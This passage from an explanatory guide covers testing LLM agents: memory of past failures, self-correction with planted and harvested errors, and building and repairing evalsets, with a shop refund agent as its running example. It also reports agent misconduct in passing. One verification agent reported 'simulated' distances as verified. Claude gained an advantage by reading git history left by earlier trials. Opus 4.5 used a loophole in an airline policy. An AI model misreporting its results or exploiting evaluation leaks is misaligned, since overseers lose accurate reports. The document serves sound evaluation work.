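| Text adventures | 30.1% | 31.9% | 43.1% |
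| Household chores | 15.4% | 16.1% | 28.5% |
| Grid navigation | 24.0% | 24.5% | 40.5% |
| Science experiments | 51.2% | 57.9% | 64.5% |
| Web shopping | 57.8% | 53.7% | 61.2% |
| Travel planning | 33.6% | 35.9% | 39.5% |

Memory raised the avoidance rate in 29 of the 36 combinations of method and task, but often only slightly. A developer could expect less than the last column shows, because no single method was best everywhere. Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on text adventures and household chores, and on each task four of the six methods did worse than no memory.

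Developers need to measure both failure avoidance and task completion, since an agent can avoid a past mistake and still fail the task, or repeat the mistake and recover. On grid navigation, the ReMem method won 33.5% of its runs, far more than any other method, but had the lowest avoidance rate, at 14.6%.

### Forgotten and over-specific lessons

Huang and colleagues conclude that agents forget early lessons as unrelated runs accumulate. In text adventures where the lesson and the test came from the same run, the avoidance rate of a method called EvoTest fell from 48.1% at distance 1 to 16.7% at distance 10. The rate for ReMem, which reviews and consolidates its memories, hardly changed, from 37.0% to 36.4%.

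But the success rate of the agent with no memory also fell, from 23.3% to 8.3%. That agent had nothing to forget, so the test cases at distance 10 may have been harder. There were also few of them. The percentages fit groups of only 11 or 12 cases, since 8.3% is one success in 12 and 36.4% is four in 11. Some forgetting is likely, but these results are not enough to estimate how much.

Some lessons were also too specific. After one run of a detective game, an agent wrote that it should go west from outside the chief's office, visit the mayor's home first and never enter the restaurant before that. This might help in the same game but is useless in another. A more general reflection on the same game was to examine new objects, read any documents and avoid repeating actions that achieve nothing.

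Over-specific lessons can also do harm. When the lesson came from one adventure game and the test from another, with no unrelated runs in between, all six memory methods scored lower than the agent with no memory. Of the six, AutoSkill avoided the target failure most often (46.2%, against 26.7% without memory) but made the least progress in the game (17.6%, against 23.9% without memory).

Broader lessons aren't a reliable remedy. In *When Should Agents Remember?*, Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested lessons on similar tasks, on tasks that only looked similar, and on tasks the agent could already do. Broad, vague lessons did more damage than specific ones on the last two kinds of task. Many of the harmful lessons became useful once the researchers narrowed the conditions for applying them. A good lesson therefore has to state when it applies, which adding detail doesn't necessarily accomplish.

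*Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* describes a lesson that failed because the agent treated a changing fact as fixed. The 2026 study followed Claude Opus 5 through a game in which the direction of a control reversed between levels. In all three runs, the agent wrongly carried the old direction into the next level. In two runs, it then rewrote its code so that it had to supply the direction each time, and at the next reversal it found the right one within a few actions. In the third, it only replaced the old direction with the new one and failed again.

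### Correct reflections and later avoidance

Huang and colleagues compared the two tests on operation failures, which are mistakes confined to a single step, to see whether agents that understood a failure were more likely to avoid it.

| What the model got right about the original failure | Cases | Avoidance rate | Avoidance rate in all other cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| That there was a failure | 3,302 | 38.5% | 25.0% |
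| That, and the steps | 745 | 34.6% | 39.6% |
| That, the steps and the cause | 363 | 48.5% | 37.3% |

Agents avoided the failure clearly more often only when their reflection was fully correct. They did especially badly when the reflection had the right steps but the wrong cause. These cases make up 382 of the 745 in the second row, and the figures imply that agents avoided the failure in only about 21% of them. A confident explanation of the wrong cause may mislead an agent more than a vague sense that something went wrong.

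The comparison doesn't prove that correct reflections cause the agent to avoid repeating mistakes, because an obvious mistake may be both easier to explain and easier to avoid. A stronger experiment would give the same agent either a correct or an incorrect explanation of the same failure and compare the results.

Diagnosis is the main bottleneck for the benchmark as a whole, but the case counts show that most of these cases dropped out at the second question. The overlap rule is strict when the mistake is a single step, because a model that names two steps, one of them correct, scores 0.5 and fails.

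### Results from newer models

Newer models still have trouble finding what went wrong. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) asked models to name the decisive mistake in 126 failed runs. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 chose the right step in 45–50% of runs, compared with 12% for random guessing. People labelled those runs after the fact, so some labels are debatable. *Who&When Pro* (2026) avoids this problem by replaying the start of successful runs and then inserting a failure into each, which gives 12,326 failed runs with known causes.

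In *LEAF*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents control of a simulated robot arm in 40 tasks, each with a hidden trap, such as a lock that opens only when the key turns anticlockwise. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on the first attempt in 50% of cases and within three attempts in 87%. To find out how much of this improvement came from having more chances, they also had fresh agents with no memory retry the tasks. Agents that kept their history did consistently better. Telling the leading models the hidden cause removed most of their errors, so they struggled more with diagnosing the problem than with acting on the diagnosis.

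Success on a retry is weak evidence that an agent will do better on new tasks. In *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents learned only from failed runs, without being told the grades. Their lessons helped them complete some of the tasks they had failed but rarely improved results on unseen ones. Reviewers found that GPT-5.6 Sol had blamed the wrong cause in 25–39% of the updates they checked, depending on the task. In four of five set-ups, agents given only lessons that people had verified did no better on unseen tasks than agents with no lessons. Learning from successful runs helped more, probably because a success shows a complete procedure that works.

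After a failed run, a telephone support agent recorded a harmful lesson that it should stop troubleshooting and transfer the case to a person if a customer couldn't find a setting after three explanations. The agent followed this rule in two later runs and failed both, although repairs were still available. In one of them, the customer was confused because the agent had presented the names of internal diagnostic tools as menu options. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues did not rerun these cases without the lesson, so they can't say whether the agent would otherwise have succeeded.

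Other methods have produced lessons that transfer. In *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026), memory built from failures on 16 tasks raised success on 86 unseen tasks by 9–17 percentage points. The gain appeared only where the new tasks still produced the kind of failure the memory addressed. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) stores lessons as adapters, small trained additions to a model, instead of written notes. Lessons from easier research questions raised accuracy on harder ones from 40.7% to 51.2%. BenchTrace doesn't cover methods that involve training.

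An agent may also ignore a correct lesson. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes a research agent whose instructions said that training a model for 100 epochs (passes through the data) caused overfitting and told it not to try this again. The agent still tried at least six times, sometimes reasoning that the context had changed.

### A test case for the refund agent

The shop's developers can adapt this design to a run in which the agent refunded £30 for the cracked kettle, left out the £4 delivery charge and closed the case. They store that run with a correct one in which the customer received £34.

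BenchTrace first asks the agent whether each of two runs contains a mistake, without showing it a score. Only one does, so answering "yes" both times would fail. BenchTrace then tells the agent which run was wrong and asks it to identify the mistaken step, which is the £30 refund request. Finally, it points to that step and asks for the cause of the mistake. A correct answer is that the policy also covers delivery when goods arrive damaged. "The agent should refund delivery" is incomplete because it leaves out the condition.

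Next, the agent writes a note for its memory and processes zero, four or nine unrelated runs, such as changes of address, none of which may involve delivery charges. The developers then put the agent in each of the following situations, just after it has looked up the order and before it requests a refund.

| Situation | Correct refund | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| The same complaint about order 4417 | £34 | Whether the agent remembers the lesson |
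| Another cracked kettle, £30 plus £6 delivery | £36 | Whether the note is tied to the original amount |
| A torn coat, £80 plus £5 delivery | £85 | Whether the lesson carries over to other goods |
| An undamaged kettle the customer no longer wants, £30 plus £4 delivery | £30 | Whether the note is too broad |
| A customer who only asks where a parcel is | Nothing | Whether the note disturbs other work |

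Code can check the total refund in the order database, which is more reliable than comparing observations, as BenchTrace does. The developers run each situation many times both with and without the note. Suppose the agent refunds the coat correctly in 6 of 30 trials without the note and 24 of 30 with it. That is a large improvement, but if the agent also starts refunding delivery to customers who changed their minds, the note needs a narrower condition.

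Tang and colleagues apply a similar rule automatically. Their system keeps a lesson only if it helps enough on the tasks it is meant for, fails on few of the look-alikes and does little harm on tasks the agent could already do. If a useful lesson fails because it is too broad, the system narrows it once and retests it. Even so, 3.6% of the lessons it kept were harmful.

A third set of trials, in which the agent gets a correct note written by the developers, helps locate the fault. If the agent succeeds with their note but not with its own, it has trouble working out the lesson or writing it down. If it fails with both, it isn't finding the note in its memory or isn't following it.

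Developers should repeat these tests when they change the model. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) reports that adding memory with the ExpeL method raised one model's success rate on household tasks from 73% to 97% but cut another's from 29% to 7%.

Deleting a bad note may not remove its effects either. Wang and colleagues point out that runs made under a wrong rule stay in the agent's history, and the agent can derive the same rule from them again. If the agent has been refunding delivery to everyone, the developers also need to remove or correct those runs, have the agent write new notes, and then repeat the test with the unwanted kettle.

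## Planted errors and an agent's own errors: testing self-correction

A stored lesson may help with the next customer, but an agent can also correct a mistake before the current run ends, as the refund agent did when it added the missing £4. A good agent may make few such mistakes, so developers usually test self-correction by starting the agent from a transcript that already contains one.

### Cutting a transcript after a mistake

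To build such a test, the shop's developers take a correct run about the cracked kettle and change the refund from £34 to £24. They change the order database to match, cut the transcript right after the refund and let the agent continue. Nothing in the transcript shows that someone else wrote the mistake.

The developers then grade noticing and repair. The agent has noticed the error if it says the refund is wrong or takes a step aimed at fixing it, and has repaired the error if refunds on the order total £34 when the run ends. Code can check the repair, but a model or a person usually has to read the transcript to grade noticing.

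With a single grade, an agent that notices a mistake but leaves it would look the same as one that never notices it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examines failed runs, including 68 in which the transcript contained evidence against the mistake before the failure showed. In 41 of these, no agent mentioned the evidence. In another 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on unchanged. One agent, whose job was to verify results, noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms in the results as verified.

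Models can also diagnose an error well but repair it badly. *ParaRecover* (Guan, Yin and Shen, 2026) gave models plans and tool results that contained errors. On the easier cases, GPT-5.2 scored 82 out of 100 for diagnosis but only 41 for revising the plan, although it eventually completed 93% of the tasks. The revision score falls if a model changes parts of the plan that were already correct.

### Transcripts without a mistake

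As in BenchTrace, an agent that always reported a mistake would get full marks for noticing. Developers therefore need a control, a transcript with no error in it, on which the agent should change nothing. The control measures the false-alarm rate:

false-alarm rate = error-free transcripts on which the agent reports or "corrects" a mistake ÷ all error-free transcripts

For the refund agent, the control is the original transcript with the £34 refund, cut at the same point. The agent should write to the customer without changing the refund. Developers should count needless comments and needless changes separately, because rechecking the order does almost no harm, while another £10 refund costs the shop money.

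Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, planted faults in the tools of six older models and also ran control trials without faults. The agents treated the tool's result as a problem in 58.8% of trials in which it was plausible but wrong, and in 26.8% of trials in which nothing was wrong. The difference shows that the agents detected some of the wrong values, but the 58.8% figure alone greatly overstates how well they did so.

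If 50 of 1,000 tool results were wrong, an agent with these rates would flag about 29 of the wrong results and 255 of the correct ones, so about nine in ten flags would be false alarms. Some of the false alarms in Kraishan's trials may be grading errors, because the model that graded the trials agreed with a person on only 86% of a sample.

Repair rates need a control too, since an agent may fail the rest of a task for unrelated reasons. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that operate a desktop computer. GPT-5.1 noticed about 34% of errors both alone and when paired with a separate model that carried out its plans on screen. When given control of a task five steps after an error, the pair completed 29% of tasks and GPT-5.1 alone completed 11%.

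Bu and colleagues conclude that the pair is better at recovering from errors it has noticed, but most of the gap comes from how well the pair and GPT-5.1 alone do the tasks in general. When the transcript contained no error, the pair completed 56% of tasks and GPT-5.1 alone completed 23%. An error in the transcript cut both success rates by about half.

A recovery step can also fix some runs and break others without changing the overall success rate. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) separates these effects by continuing from the same state with and without the recovery step and comparing the paired runs.

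### Small models trained to correct planted errors

A good result on planted errors is useful only if it helps predict how an agent handles its own errors. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, compared the two kinds of error in versions of Qwen2.5, gemma-3 and Llama-3.2 with about 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. They trained the models on worked solutions to two tasks, multiplying four-digit numbers and solving 4×4 Sudokus.

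In 80% of the solutions, every step was correct. In each of the others, Wu and colleagues planted one to four wrong steps and followed each with "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. They trained the models to produce the admission and the correction, but not the mistake.

The researchers cut each solution just after its first wrong step and let the model continue. The model counted as recognising the error if its next step admitted it, and as correcting the error if the step after that was right. Some solutions had planted errors. Others had natural errors made by a second copy of the same model, trained only on correct solutions, so the "own" errors in the table are not strictly those of the model under test.

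| Model and task | Measure | Planted errors | Own errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | Recognised | 94% | 8% |
| gemma-3, multiplication | Recognised | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | Recognised | 100% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | Corrected | 99% | 40% |

Recognition also fell sharply for gemma-3 on Sudoku and for Llama-3.2 on both tasks. The exception was Qwen2.5 on multiplication, which still recognised most of its own errors. But it corrected fewer than half, and in a quarter of its failed corrections it repeated the same wrong step.

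The planted errors were realistic, at least for multiplication. Wu and colleagues took 100 natural errors from each model and generated 10,000 planted errors for the same step. The planted errors included an exact match for 95.3% of Qwen2.5's natural errors, 96.0% of Llama-3.2's and 99.0% of gemma-3's. This check didn't cover Sudoku, so the fall from 94% to 8% may partly reflect less realistic planted errors.

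The drop probably occurs because the model is likely to repeat its own errors when it retries the steps where it made them. Planted errors are easier to catch because they fall on random steps, which the model could usually work out correctly, so the wrong answer differs from what it would have written. The refund agent could have the same problem. A refund of £24 matches nothing in the order record, but £30 is the price of the kettle, so an agent that has overlooked the delivery rule will not detect the error in a £30 refund.

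A high score on planted errors therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent will catch its own errors, even when the two kinds look alike. Developers have to test directly whether the agent catches its own.

The experiment doesn't show that a large modern agent would have a similar drop. The models were very small, and training them on planted errors probably raised their scores on that kind of error. They also had no tools whose results could expose a mistake, and only one phrasing counted as recognition. Wu and colleagues did not penalise models for admitting an error after a correct step, so there is no false-alarm rate to compare with the recognition rates.

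Experiments on larger models show that it also matters where the tester puts the error. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same wrong answer either in the user's message or in the model's own response. Tsui defines the blind spot as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's response ÷ accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

The self-correction blind spot, the relative drop in accuracy when an error is in the model's own response instead of the user's message, averaged 64.5% across 14 models without built-in reasoning. At that level, a model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the user made the error does so only 28% of the time when the error is in its own response. Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the average blind spot by 89.3%, so the models could correct many of these errors but usually didn't start to without the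 added word.

Natural errors were harder to catch. When Tsui presented errors that models had made and left uncorrected as the user's, the models caught only 4.3–10.8% of them. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Catch Their Own Mistakes?*, found a similar gap in dialogues with planted tool-use errors, where twelve models were much worse at finding and repairing errors in their own work than at criticising someone else's.

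A test of self-correction should therefore plant the error in the agent's own earlier steps. The proposed Gemini CLI test planted it in the user's code, which probably makes the test easier to pass.

### Recovery without an admission

Agents' responses to their mistakes are more encouraging in real runs. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,259 runs by agents that operate computers and websites in *When to Intervene?*. Two models marked the errors, and three researchers checked every one. The final dataset, ReInBench, contains 1,403 errors, and the agents recovered from 725 of them without outside help.

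| Model | Tasks | Errors | Recovered | Median steps to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Desktop | 588 | 45.6% | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Desktop | 343 | 65.9% | 2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Desktop | 271 | 60.9% | 2 |
| GPT-5 | Web | 201 | 32.8% | 3 |

GPT-5's figure isn't comparable with the others, because it attempted different tasks. The web records also had no screenshots, so some recoveries may have left no visible evidence. The other three models attempted much the same tasks. On the tasks where all three made errors, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 43.8%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 64.4% and Kimi K2.5 from 52.7%.

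Some recoveries took far longer than the median, up to 78 steps on the desktop and 48 on the web. A test that stops the agent after two or three steps would fail many agents that were about to recover.

Duan and colleagues found no visible recognition of the error in 172 of the 725 recoveries. In their example, an agent choosing between two products keeps switching between the product pages even though it already has the information it needs. It eventually selects the right product without mentioning the wasted steps.

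A test that required the agent to say it had made a mistake would fail all 172 of these recoveries, or 24%. It would probably fail others too, because Duan and colleagues also counted a targeted correction as recognition, even if the agent said nothing about it. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) reports the same behavior in a more controlled setting, where models often worked out the right answer without flagging the wrong claim they had started from.

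Most tests, then, should pass or fail an agent on whether it repairs the error. Whether it noticed the error should help developers find out why it failed. A silent recovery is still weak evidence of reflection, since the shopping agent may have left its loop by chance. Silence is also wrong when the agent has passed its mistake on to someone else. If the refund agent has already told the customer to expect £24, it has to correct the message as well as the payment.

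Repairing one error is usually not enough if others remain. Agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from every error in the run, 18.0% when they recovered from only some, and 20.6% when they recovered from none. Harder tasks may cause both more errors and more failures, but a tester should still check whether the agent completes the whole task as well as whether it repairs the planted error.

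Recovery was much rarer in the small open-weight model Qwen3-8B. In *ReflectPO*, Li and Cai (2026) measured how often the model later corrected a wrong step, and how often it corrected every wrong step in runs with at least one.

| Benchmark | Wrong steps corrected | Runs with every error corrected |
|---|---|---|
| BFCL-v3, multi-step tool use | 19.18% | 17.95% |
| τ²-Bench, customer service | 17.48% | 3.37% |
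| Overall | 18.74% | 14.19% |

The model's size probably explains part of the difference from Duan and colleagues' results, but the two studies also count errors differently. Duan and colleagues treat several failed attempts to fix one problem as a single error, while Li and Cai count every wrong step. Li and Cai also relied on one model, GPT-5.6 Terra, to identify the errors and decide whether the agent had corrected them.

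Li and Cai then trained Qwen3-8B on runs that resumed from a saved state with a hint about what had gone wrong. The share of wrong steps corrected was only 2.49 percentage points higher than with a standard training method, which had barely changed that share. Training also reduced the number of errors, so a developer who looked only at the recovery rate would miss part of the benefit.

In one of their examples, the agent corrects a mistake without getting an error message. A user wanted a budget limit worth 20,000 yuan. The agent converted the sum to $2,857.14 but, in the same step, set the limit to 20,000 dollars. Both tools reported success. The agent then noticed that it had used the wrong currency and set the limit again.

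### Tools that fail or respond slowly

Developers can also plant the error in a tool's response instead of in the agent's steps. ADK's *Environment simulation for evaluations* describes a simulator, still experimental, that intercepts a tool call and returns an error, a fixed response or a response delayed by up to 120 seconds. The shop's developers could make every refund on order 4417 return "Payment declined" while other orders work normally. They could also make a random 30% of calls fail and store the random seed to repeat the test.

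Kraishan's results show why a test needs to plant wrong values as well as error messages. The last column gives the share of trials that ended in the same state as the same model's run without a planted fault.

| Planted fault | Agent treated the result as a problem | Same final state as a fault-free run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% |
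| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Plausible wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% |

Two fault-free runs matched only 63.3% of the time, so the missing tool was the only fault that clearly did harm. A developer who ran each task only once without a fault might blame timeouts for a 40% failure rate that is mostly ordinary variation between runs.

The wrong values look harmless in the last column because an agent can repeat a wrong value to the user and still leave the database correct. A test with wrong values therefore has to check the reply as well as the database.

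Instructing a pair of Claude Haiku 4.5 models to check every tool result made no measurable difference to how often they noticed faults. Across three model families, the share of faults noticed was 9.3 percentage points lower with extended reasoning than without it. Models with extended reasoning changed their next action more often, but did not recover more often.

A timeout on a refund needs two tests. If the payment failed, the agent should try again. If the payment went through but the confirmation hasn't arrived, an agent that tries again will pay twice. ADK's simulator returns its own response in place of the real call, so no payment takes place and it covers only the first case. For the second, developers need a stand-in that records the payment in the database and then reports a timeout.

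The right behaviour also depends on how long the fault lasts. Each of Kraishan's faults occurred only once, so the agent could recover by retrying. ADK's documentation describes no setting that makes a tool fail once and then work. If the simulated refund fails every time, the agent should stop retrying and tell the customer, and the grader has to count that as correct.

### Combining planted and harvested errors

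A harvested error is a mistake that developers take from an agent's real runs and turn into a test. Developers need both harvested and planted errors to test self-correction. With a planted error, the developer knows exactly where the mistake is and what would repair it, and can test a rare, expensive mistake, such as a refund to the wrong customer, before it happens. But developers tend to plant errors that are easy to think of.

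Bu and colleagues found this bias in training data for computer-operating agents. Most errors in the data were simple slips that were obvious immediately, while agents' real failures often came from poor planning and surfaced several steps later. In ParaRecover, Guan and colleagues use real runs to represent natural failures and add planted errors for variety and difficulty.

Harvesting takes more work. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) describes the procedure for computer-operating agents:

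1. Find the step that caused a failed run to go wrong.
2. Repair any unrelated mistakes before that step, so that the test contains only one error.
3. Replay the run and check that it produces the same state as before.
4. Hand control to the agent under test immediately after the error, or 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 steps later.

The later handovers matter because a mistake becomes harder to undo as the agent builds on it. In Bu and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-VL-Plus completed 46% of tasks when it took over one step after the error and 34% when it took over five steps after.

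Harvested errors need controls as well. *AndroidFlux* (Lim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) restored a phone to its state just before an error and just after it, and ran each agent from both points. In 65 cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 36 tasks from before the error and 31 from after it. GPT-5.6 Terra completed 26 and 28. These differences are small enough to be chance, but the runs from before the error suggest that most of GPT-5.6 Terra's failures after it would have happened anyway. The errors came from a pool of other models, so the test also measures how well an agent takes over another agent's work. To test self-correction, the shop's developers should harvest errors from their own agent.

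The source of the errors also limits what the score means. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* uses a task only if the agent failed it in all three attempts, which selects errors that the agent is bad at correcting. The test is therefore demanding, but it can't show how often the agent recovers in ordinary use. To estimate that, developers also have to sample errors from successful runs, as Duan and colleagues did.

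For the refund agent, a reasonable set would include the planted £24 refund, a harvested run in which the agent paid £30 and forgot the delivery charge, and the correct £34 refund as a control, all cut at the same point. The developers should report the three results separately, so that readers can see a poor score on harvested errors even when the score on planted errors is good.

When the developers change the model, they need to collect the agent's mistakes again, because the old model's mistakes are no longer the agent's own. The old cases can stay in the regression suite if the new agent passes them.

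## Anthropic's evalsets: building, correcting and maintaining them

Developers can also turn a harvested mistake into an ordinary scenario, in which the agent starts from the beginning and has to avoid the mistake. Anthropic recommends building a first evalset from such failures. Its January 2026 guide covers evalsets from writing the first cases to long-term maintenance, and describes several flawed tests written by Anthropic or other developers.

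### The first 20 to 50 cases

Anthropic finds that teams put off evals because they think they need hundreds of tasks, and suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple ones drawn from real failures. Early in development, most changes to an agent have large effects, which can be detected with a small set. On 40 cases, a rise from 50% to 80% means 12 more passes, which is unlikely to be chance. A rise from 90% to 93% means about one more pass, which could easily be chance, so a mature agent needs more cases or more trials of each.

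A team without users can begin with the checks it already does by hand before a release. Once the agent is live, bug reports and the support queue are better sources, and Anthropic advises prioritizing the failures that affect users most. The developers of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, first worked from employee and user feedback. They then added evals for narrow behaviors such as concise answers and file edits, and later for over-engineering. Teams that wait too long to build evals have to work out their success criteria from a live system.

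### Tasks that two experts would grade alike

In a good task, two experts working independently would reach the same verdict on whether a run passed. Suppose a customer of the shop complains that a mug "looks different from the picture". One expert might treat the mug as misdescribed and refund the delivery charge, while another might decide the customer had changed their mind. The developers need to add a detail that settles the question, such as that the picture showed a blue mug and the parcel contained a green one.

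The task also has to state everything the grader checks. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, found that an agent could fail through no fault of its own if a task asked for a script without saying where to save it and the tests checked only one location. Anthropic recommends writing a reference solution for each task, a known output that passes every grader, to show that the task is solvable. If a leading model fails 100 out of 100 trials, the task is probably broken.

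A reference solution can't show that a grader is too lenient. *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* lists "pass by doing nothing" among the faults of τ-bench. The shop's suite has the same weakness wherever the correct refund is £0, because an agent that never replies leaves the database in the right state. The developers can find these cases by running a dummy agent that does nothing, and then require a suitable reply as well as the right database state.

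Faulty tasks are common even in tests that many laboratories use. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, reviewed every airline and retail task in τ-bench by hand. They judged 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 retail instructions too vague. In one type of vague task, the simulated customer asks to pay with "the credit card" but has two on file, and the grader accepts only one. Some answer keys also broke the benchmark's own policy, including one that required the agent to exchange an item for the identical item.

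Cuadron and colleagues estimate that these faults limited scores to about 70% on the airline tasks and 92% on the retail tasks. They corrected the answers, clarified the instructions and reran the same models.

| Model | Original airline tasks | Corrected airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-235B (Thinking) | 49.3% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% |

GPT-5 came last on the original tasks and first on the corrected ones. With 50 tasks, the differences between the original scores were small enough to be noise, but a developer using those scores to choose a model could easily have picked the wrong one.

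Removing faulty tasks is quicker than repairing them, but it reduces coverage. Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard kept only 26 of the 50 airline tasks, according to its page *Benchmark*. Some of the excluded tasks had become impossible because they referred to dates that had passed. τ³-bench, the latest version of Yao and colleagues' benchmark, includes repairs from outside audits and several from Anthropic.

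### Cases where the agent should not act

When Anthropic added web search to its chat application, Claude.ai, it wanted the model to search only when necessary. A test set containing only questions that need a search would reward a model that searches for almost everything. The team therefore included both questions that need a search, such as today's weather, and questions that don't, such as who founded Apple. Getting the balance right took many rounds of changes to both the prompts and the eval. Gemini CLI's weather test covers only the case where a search is needed.

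With 20 questions of each type, a model that always searches and a model that never searches both score 50%, so the developers need both error rates to tell them apart. The combined score also doesn't predict how often the model will make the right choice in real use. Suppose a model searches in 95% of the cases that need it and in 20% of those that don't. It scores 87.5% on the balanced set, but if only one real question in ten needs a search, it makes the right choice for 81.5% of users' questions.

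In the refund suite, the case of the unwanted kettle balances the case of the cracked one.

### A score that rose from 42% to 95%

In CORE-Bench, agents try to reproduce the results of scientific papers from the papers' code and data. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42%. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, then found problems with the test, and the score eventually reached 95%. The benchmark's maintainers report in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (2025) that replacing their standard harness with Claude Code raised the score to 78%, and that correcting the grading added the remaining 17 points.

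The harness therefore accounts for about two thirds of the rise. But Claude Opus 4.1 scored almost 10 points higher with the maintainers' harness than with Claude Code. A developer who tests a new model only in a harness built for the old one may reject a better model.

The grading fault came from a reasonable attempt to allow for variation. The maintainers ran each task three times and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval, the range in which a further run should fall. With three runs, the standard formula gives

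accepted range = average ± about 5 × standard deviation

If the runs give 96.1, 96.2 and 96.3, the grader accepts anything from about 95.7 to 96.7. If all three runs give exactly the same number, the standard deviation is zero and the grader rejects even a rounded version of that number. Anthropic mentions a grader that marked 96.12 wrong because the expected answer was 96.124991….

Rounding and vague instructions affected eight tasks. The maintainers read Opus 4.5's answers to these tasks and marked all eight correct. They removed a ninth task because it needed a dataset from a web address that no longer worked. These problems had been hard to see when the best agents scored about 20%, since few runs got far enough to produce a correct answer in an unexpected form.

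Re-marking one model's failures can only raise its score. A fair comparison also requires re-marking the older models' answers and a sample of passes, because wrong answers that the grader passed don't appear among the failures.

Anthropic describes another fault in tasks by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. The instructions were to reach a certain score, but the grader passed only agents that exceeded it. Claude followed the instructions and lost marks, while models that ignored the stated target did better.

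### A loophole in the airline's policy

Some disputed failures come from an unclear policy. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* describes the flight-booking task that the model failed as written. A customer with a basic economy ticket wanted to fly two days later. The airline's policy ruled out changing flights on such tickets, so the grader treated a refusal as the correct answer. But the policy also let any passenger change cabin, and let passengers in other cabins change flights. Opus 4.5 proposed upgrading the ticket first and then moving the flights, which would cost the customer more but get them the trip they needed.

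Whether that answer should pass depends on what the airline intended. Anthropic's system card, which thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.5*, reports that the model stopped using the loophole when the policy stated that it was meant to prevent every way of making a change. Two experts could have disagreed about the original task, so it needed repair either way. The grader should accept both answers if the airline is happy with the upgrade; otherwise, the policy should state that the upgrade isn't allowed.

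### Trials that help later trials

In some of Anthropic's internal evals, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the git history (the record of changes to a codebase) from earlier trials. Shared resources can also lower scores, for example when several trials share memory and it runs out. In both cases the trials are no longer independent, so calculations such as pass^k don't apply.

A sample pipeline in a course by Anthropic shows one way to isolate a run. For each eval, a script copies the code as it stood before the task, deletes the eval files so that the agent can't find the checks on its work, and adds the instructions under test. The agent can read and edit files and run the project's tests. The copy still shares the project's full git history, including the engineers' own solution, but the agent has no permission to run git commands.

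### Calibrating a model grader

To calibrate a model grader, developers have people grade a sample of transcripts and compare their verdicts with the grader's. Anthropic advises grading each quality, such as empathy or accuracy, with a separate rubric and model call. It also suggests letting the grader answer "Unknown" when it lacks the information to decide. Once the grader agrees closely with experts, occasional human checks are enough.

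*Continuous Process-Level Evaluation for Evolving Enterprise AI Agent Skills* (Vo, Doshi and Sheinin, 2026) gives an example from IBM, in which two of its authors reviewed 60 randomly chosen verdicts by a model grader and agreed with 57 (95%). With a sample this small, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 86% to 98%, and the reviewers were checking their own system.

A model grader can also agree with people at a high rate while missing most bad answers. In this invented sample, people and a model graded the same 100 replies from the refund agent.

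| | People judged it good | People judged it bad |
|---|---|---|
| Model passed it | 76 | 6 |
| Model failed it | 4 | 14 |

The grader's verdicts match people's on 90 of the 100 replies, but it passes 30% of the bad ones. This is easy to overlook because its overall pass rate, 82%, is close to the true 80%. If the agent gets worse and only half its replies are good, the grader will pass 95% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones, for an overall pass rate of 62.5%. A fall of 30 points will then look like a fall of less than 20. Developers should therefore measure separately how often the grader passes bad replies and how often it fails good ones, and repeat the comparison when they change the grader's model or rubric.

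Graders written in code need the same check. Vo and colleagues cite a test of AgentEval, a tool for evaluating agents, in which 47 hand-written rules caught only 58% of the failures that people had marked.

### Turning users' feedback into cases

*How we built a real-world evaluation platform for autonomous SRE agents* (Barton, 2026) gives figures on the upkeep of an evalset at Datadog, a company that monitors computer systems for its customers. The evalset tests Bits Investigation, an agent that looks for the causes of outages. Each case contains the true cause of an outage and a snapshot of the evidence available at the time.

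The early cases were too easy because their snapshots held only evidence related to the cause, while in real investigations the agent also has to deal with unrelated errors and services. Monitoring data expires, so the developers couldn't add the missing evidence. They discarded many cases and generated new ones with broader snapshots, which cut the number of cases by 35% and the pass rate by roughly 11%. The new results were more useful, since Barton reports that they predicted how the agent performed in production.

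Datadog first wrote cases by hand, then began generating them from customers' feedback on real investigations, which produced about ten times as many cases. Reviewers couldn't keep up until the developers had Bits draft an explanation of each outage for reviewers to check. This cut the review time per case by more than 95% in a week.

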